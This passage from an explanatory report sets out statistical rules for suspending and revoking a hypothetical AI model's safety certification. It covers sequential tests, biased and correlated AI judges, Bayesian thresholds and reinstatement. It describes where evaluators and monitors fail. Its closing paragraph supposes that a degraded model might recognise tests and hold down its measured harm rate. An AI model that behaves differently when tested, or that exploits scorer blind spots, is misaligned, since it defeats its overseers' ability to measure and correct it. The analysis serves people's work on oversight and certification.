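- Wald's sequential test: update a running score after every prompt and stop when it reaches an upper or lower limit.
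- Graded zones: keep the level at 0 to 9 harmful outputs in 500, revoke at 15 or more, and run a second evaluation in between, revoking if Alder fails that too.

| Rule | Sound model revoked | Degraded model revoked | Average prompts (sound / degraded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 3.1% | 93.3% | 500 / 500 |
| Two-of-three | 0.3% | 98.7% | 1,030 / 1,060 |
| Pooled test | 0.04% | 99.3% | 1,500 / 1,500 |
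| Wald's test | at most 0.3% | about 99% | about 500 / 460 |
| Graded zones | 0.1% | 90.6% | 515 / 700 |

The averages for two-of-three assume that the body skips the third evaluation when the first two agree.

A rule that revokes certification after one failure would revoke about 32% of sound models over a year of monthly evaluations, even though its error rate may look tolerable for a single evaluation. Requiring failures in two of the latest three evaluations would lower that to about 2%. However, this rule needs at least two monthly evaluations to catch a degraded model, while the one-failure rule usually catches it at the first.

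The pooled test makes fewer errors of both kinds than two-of-three because it uses the number of harmful outputs, not just whether each evaluation passed. If three evaluations find 9, 9 and 25 harmful outputs, Alder passes under two-of-three, even though the total of 43 in 1,500 is almost exactly what a degraded model would produce. If they find 10, 10 and 0, Alder fails, even though the total of 20 is much more typical of a sound model. Two-of-three is still useful when the evaluations test different things and the body can't sensibly add their counts together.

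The graded rule protects a sound model well and costs little, but it misses more degraded models than the one-failure rule because some of them pass the second evaluation. A 2005 guide from the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center (RAC) gives a similar two-stage example. A device passes if at least 16 of 20 units survive a test, and gets a second batch of 20 if 14 or 15 survive. The second batch raises a good device's chance of passing from 95.7% to 98.2%, which RAC presents as the method's main advantage. By the same arithmetic, it also raises a bad device's chance from 63% to 67%.

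The boundary at 15 comes from banking. According to cfrm17's *Backtesting exception KPI*, the red zone starts at the lowest count that an accurate model has at least a 99.99% chance of not exceeding. For a sound Alder, that count is 15.

### How Wald's test saves prompts

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test that adds up the logarithms of likelihood ratios. A harmful output is three times as likely from a degraded Alder as from a sound one, so it adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.099, to the score. A harmless output is slightly more likely from a sound Alder, so it adds ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.0204.

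The limits depend on the errors the body will accept:

upper limit = ln((1 − β) / α), lower limit = ln(β / (1 − α))

Here α is the chance of false revocation and β is the chance of missing a degraded model. If α is 0.3% and β is 1%, the limits are 5.80 and −4.60. The body revokes when the score reaches the upper limit, keeps the level when it reaches the lower one, and otherwise sends another prompt. In terms of harmful outputs, the rule is:

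| Prompts so far | Keep the level at | Revoke at |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 10 or more |
| 500 | 5 or fewer | 15 or more |
| 1,000 | 14 or fewer | 24 or more |
| 1,500 | 23 or fewer | 33 or more |

Alder can keep its level after 226 harmless outputs in a row, or lose it if 6 of the first 44 are harmful. The test saves prompts because most models produce clear evidence early. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Sequential analysis* credits Wald with showing that such a test needs considerably fewer observations on average than one with a fixed sample size.

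The test saves the fewest prompts when a model is borderline. If Alder's true rate were 1.8%, the score would not tend to rise or fall, and the test would need about 1,200 prompts on average and sometimes several thousand. A certificate should therefore specify a maximum number of prompts and what happens if the test reaches it.

A body that prefers its pooled test can also stop it early. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) calculate after each result the chance that the full test will end in rejection if the model is sound from then on. Suppose Alder has produced 25 harmful outputs in the first 600 prompts. It will fail if it produces at least 5 more in the remaining 900, and even a sound model would have about a 95% chance of doing so. If the body revokes whenever this chance passes 90%, its risk of false revocation rises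 from 0.039% to at most 0.043%.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, extend sequential testing to campaigns by expert attackers. Their method tests two claims at once: that the model has no failure mode below a performance threshold, and that the auditor has a strategy that will find one. It sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Passing such an audit is strong evidence of safety only if the auditor is skilled enough to find the model's weaknesses.

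### When every scorer makes the same mistake

All these error rates assume that the scorer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a 2026 paper on AI judges, gives a formula that shows what happens when it isn't:

measured harm rate = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f

Here θ is the true harm rate, s is the share of harmful outputs that the scorer catches, and f is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. If a scorer catches everything but wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, a sound Alder appears to have a harm rate of about 2%. If every evaluator uses that scorer, the rules revoke a sound model this often:

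| Rule | Correct scorer | Scorer that adds one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 3.1% | 54% |
| Two-of-three | 0.3% | 56% |
| Pooled test | 0.04% | 52.5% |
| Wald's test | at most 0.3% | about 65% |
| Graded zones | 0.1% | 33% |

The two-of-three rule now does slightly worse than a single evaluation, because requiring a majority makes the wrong answer more common once a sound model is more likely to fail than to pass. The same percentages would apply to a correctly scored model with a true rate of 2%, so an evaluator can't tell from the counts alone whether the model is moderately degraded or the scorer is faulty.

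An error of one percentage point is small for an AI judge. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process speech, compared an AI judge's labels with people's on 500 outputs. The judge flagged 43 (14%) of the 314 outputs that people called safe and missed 3 of the 186 they called unsafe. Such errors can also change how attacks rank. In one example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after researchers corrected for false positives.

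Scorers can also miss harmful outputs. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in agents handling transactions. If Alder's scorer caught only a fifth of harmful outputs and never raised a false alarm, a degraded Alder would appear to have a harm rate of 0.6%, which is better than its certificate requires. The chance that a single evaluation would fail the model would then be only about 1 in 1,000.

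*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from outputs that people have labelled, then rearranging the formula to correct the measured rate. But estimating f accurately takes many labels. If people check 500 harmless outputs and find the scorer wrongly flagged five, the 95% interval for f runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. That uncertainty is as large as the difference between a sound Alder and a degraded one.

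Having experts read every flagged output would take less work, since the biased scorer would flag only about ten outputs from a sound Alder. The experts should also read a random sample of the unflagged outputs. If a scorer has missed four fifths of a degraded Alder's harmful outputs, reading 100 unflagged outputs gives about a 91% chance of finding at least one harmful one.

### How different the evaluators need to be

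A certifying body that uses AI judges from several companies may still get shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven model families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, so their nine votes held about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

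Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when every judge received the same prompt.

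Errors this closely related would make a second failure much weaker evidence against Alder. If two evaluations' results had a correlation of 0.56, a sound Alder would fail both 1.8% of the time, about 18 times as often as if they were independent. Whole evaluations could be more or less correlated than individual judgements, so a certifying body would need to measure their correlation on reference models.

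Hossain and colleagues found a much weaker correlation, 0.07, between leading models and smaller ones with public weights. Adding five smaller judges to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the smaller judges also made more mistakes. The mixed panel's majority was more accurate than that of the three leading judges on comparisons about safety (71% against 68%), but slightly less accurate on general questions (91.5% against 93.3%). Adding a weaker judge only because it is different can therefore make a panel less accurate.

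For Alder, the certifying body should require differences in four areas:

- Evaluators should come from organisations with separate staff and funding, and the second team should not see the first team's results until it has finished.
- Test items should have different authors and templates but cover the same harms, in proportions that the certificate specifies.
- The two scorers should use different instructions and different kinds of model, and experts should check the outputs that decide the result.
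- One evaluator should use the harness named in the certificate, and the other should build its own with the same tools and permissions.

But if everything differs, nobody can tell why two evaluators disagree, so each should also run the side-by-side comparison with the stored copy of the certified version. If the stored copy also fails and experts confirm the harm, the original certificate was wrong.

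### What a failure means before and after testing

Bayes' rule combines a test result with what evaluators believed beforehand. Suppose that 5% of models like Alder have degraded by the time of a check, so the odds of degradation are 1 to 19. A failed evaluation is 30 times as likely from a degraded model as from a sound one (93.3% divided by 3.1%):

odds after one failure = (1/19) × 30 ≈ 1.6, a probability of about 61%

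A second independent failure multiplies the odds by 30 again and raises the probability to about 98%. If the two evaluations were correlated at 0.56, the probability would be only about 73%. If both used the scorer that adds one percentage point, it would be about 15%.

The starting probability also matters. After one failure, the probability of degradation is 23% if the body started at 1% and 88% if it started at 20%. A recent change to the model or a credible complaint could justify a higher starting probability, but the body should choose it before seeing the result.

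The count of harmful outputs is more informative than the word "failed". These are the probabilities for a single evaluation of 500 prompts, again starting from 5%:

| Harmful outputs | Probability that Alder has degraded |
|---|---|
| 5 | under 0.1% |
| 9 | 4% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 12 | 57% |
| 14 | 93% |
| 15 | 97% |

A model that barely fails is probably still sound. The 61% figure is an average over all failures, many of which involve far more than ten harmful outputs.

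### Separate thresholds for suspension and revocation

A certifying body should act when the expected cost of waiting is greater than the expected cost of acting. Let F be the cost of acting against a sound model and M the cost of failing to act against a degraded one. If the probability of degradation is P, waiting costs P × M on average and acting costs (1 − P) × F. The body should therefore act when:

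P > F / (F + M)

Suppose an investigation takes two weeks. Suppose also that wrongly suspending Alder for that time does 1 unit of harm to its developer and customers, and leaving a degraded Alder in use does 9 units of harm to the public. Alder should then be suspended if the probability that it is degraded is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

Once the body has suspended Alder, customers are no longer exposed, so waiting does much less harm. Another two weeks of investigating a degraded model might mean a loss of 2 units, mostly in staff time and uncertainty. Wrongly revoking a sound model's certification might mean a loss of 38, because customers would leave and the developer would have to qualify again. The threshold for revocation is 38/(38 + 2), or 95%.

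With these invented figures for how bad each mistake would be, ten harmful outputs in 500 are enough to suspend Alder and fifteen are enough to revoke its level. These limits match the graded zones, but different figures or a different starting probability could easily have moved them. If missing a degraded model were 100 times as bad as a wrongful suspension, the ratio in one of Kaur's examples, the threshold for suspension would be about 1%. The body would then have suspended Alder before testing it, because it started from a 5% probability that the model had degraded. A certificate whose figures and starting probability conflict in this way needs revising before anyone relies on it.

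The calculation also assumes that the scorer is accurate. A body that revoked Alder's certification after one evaluation with fifteen harmful outputs would have no protection against a faulty scorer, so it should suspend the model and get independent confirmation before revoking.

### When one severe failure is enough

Suppose Alder is certified as unable to write working code that disables hospital equipment, and an evaluator reports that it has written such code. The main doubt is whether the report is correct. If evaluators would wrongly confirm such a failure 1% of the time, the finding raises the probability that Alder can write such code from 5% to at most about 84%. That is enough to suspend the certificate but below the 95% needed to revoke it. To reach 95%, the false-confirmation rate would have to be below about 1 in 360. Confirmation by two experts would easily meet that standard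 if each wrongly confirms 1% of the time and their errors are independent.

One verified failure should therefore be enough to revoke a level if the certificate lists the behaviour as disqualifying, the records show that the certified version produced it under the stated conditions of use, and two qualified people have independently confirmed that the output would work. Evaluators don't need to reproduce the failure on demand if it was reliably logged.

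If the certificate allows the behaviour at a very low rate instead of ruling it out, one failure may justify only a suspension. In the earlier example with a certified rate of 1 in 100,000, the model still had a 24% chance of being safe after one harmful output, which is too high for revocation.

The body can still use judgement about how quickly to act. In New York State, according to the Wadsworth Center, a laboratory that fails repeatedly gets either a two-week notice or an order to stop testing, depending on its past performance, the immediate danger to patients and the cause of the failures. An AI certifier could similarly give a developer a short time to repair a moderate problem, but should stop use of a model with a demonstrated ability to cause severe harm.

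### Two passes are a weak test of recovery

Suppose that Alder loses its level, and its developer repairs it and asks for reinstatement. Under the laboratories' rule of two consecutive passes, its chance of success would be:

| True harm rate after the repair | Two passes of 500 prompts each | One test of 2,000 prompts, fewer than 30 harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 98% |
| 2% | 21% | 4% |
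| 3% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

Requiring two passes almost always keeps out a model whose harm rate is still 3%. But a half-repaired model, with twice the harm rate its certificate allows, has about a 20% chance of returning. If the developer could try three times, that chance would rise to about 50%. The larger test is better for both sides, because it also reinstates more fully repaired models.

Passes are also less convincing if the model hasn't changed since it failed. After two failures and two passes by the same version, the probability that Alder is degraded is still about 18%, which is high enough to justify suspension. The developer should therefore explain what caused the failures and what it repaired. MediaLab, which trains laboratory staff, notes that a laboratory can arrange extra tests outside the normal schedule. A developer that repairs its model quickly should have the same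 option, as long as every attempt counts.

### A combined protocol

The protocol below is new and combines these calculations with the older rules. No certifying body is known to have adopted or tested it, and its numbers are for Alder.

1. Before certifying the model, publish the allowed and unacceptable harm rates, the scoring rule, the harness, the list of disqualifying behaviours and the error rates of the whole procedure. Kaur recommends registering the harms, detectable rates and decision criteria in advance, so that nobody can reinterpret the result later.
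2. Test 500 new prompts each month and after every material change. Experts check every flagged output and 100 of the others.
3. If fewer than 10 outputs are harmful, keep the level. At 10 or more, save the records and look for testing errors. Meanwhile, require human approval of risky actions at 10 to 14, and suspend the level at 15 or more.
4. Have an independent evaluator run Wald's test on new prompts, starting from a score of zero, alongside the stored copy of the certified version. Revoke only if the current version reaches the upper limit, the stored copy doesn't, and the result recurs on a second date. If the test is undecided after 3,000 prompts, downgrade the model to a level that keeps the restrictions.
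5. For a disqualifying behaviour, suspend the level immediately, and revoke it after two experts have confirmed the output and the records.
6. Give the developer the evidence and a chance to respond before revocation becomes final. Keep the suspension in place during an appeal.
7. Reinstate the level only after the developer has explained the cause and an independent evaluator has run the 2,000-prompt test. Count every attempt, and check that the repair hasn't simply made the model refuse harmless requests.

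If the evaluators' errors are unrelated, the monthly check followed by one run of Wald's test would revoke a sound Alder about once in 10,000 months. It would catch a degraded one in the first month about 92% of the time. Requiring the same result on a second date would cut false revocations to about one in several million months and lower the catch rate only to about 91%.

### Objections to the protocol

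A developer could fairly complain about the number of false alarms. About 32% of sound models would face restrictions or a suspension at least once a year, though very few would lose their level. Most of these cases would involve 10 to 14 harmful outputs, so customers would have to approve risky actions for a few days. The body could start restrictions at 12 harmful outputs instead of 10, which would cut the monthly false-alarm rate from 3.1% to about 0.5%, but it would then miss about 18% of degraded models at each check, up from 7%.

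Another objection is that real models don't have only two possible harm rates. Alder might get worse at one kind of task while improving at others, so its overall rate could stay at 1%. Separate limits for each serious kind of harm would help, but each limit needs enough prompts and adds to the risk of a false alarm. The certificate should at least list the chance of revocation at several true harm rates, including 2%, where these rules do little better than a coin toss.

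The independence that the protocol needs may also be unavailable. Few organisations can test frontier models, and many of them use the same AI judges. Human experts don't fully solve this, because people share some mistakes too. Sequential tests can tolerate only some kinds of dependence. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that its sequential certificate doesn't need independence as long as the chance of success on each new task, given all earlier results, stays within the assumed limit. In one of its examples, a hidden common factor gives a 50% chance that every task succeeds, and the certificate is wrong half of the time instead of the intended 5%.

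Long tasks are expensive to repeat. Evaluators can run 500 short prompts cheaply, but the UK institute ran its simulated network attack only ten times per model. For such tests, evaluators would have to score partial progress or rely on a few verified severe failures, and the error rates calculated for Alder would not apply.

The most damaging objection is that a degraded Alder might recognise tests and keep its measured rate at 1%, no matter how independent the evaluators were. The protocol could then detect the degradation only through records of real use or a customer's report of a severe failure.
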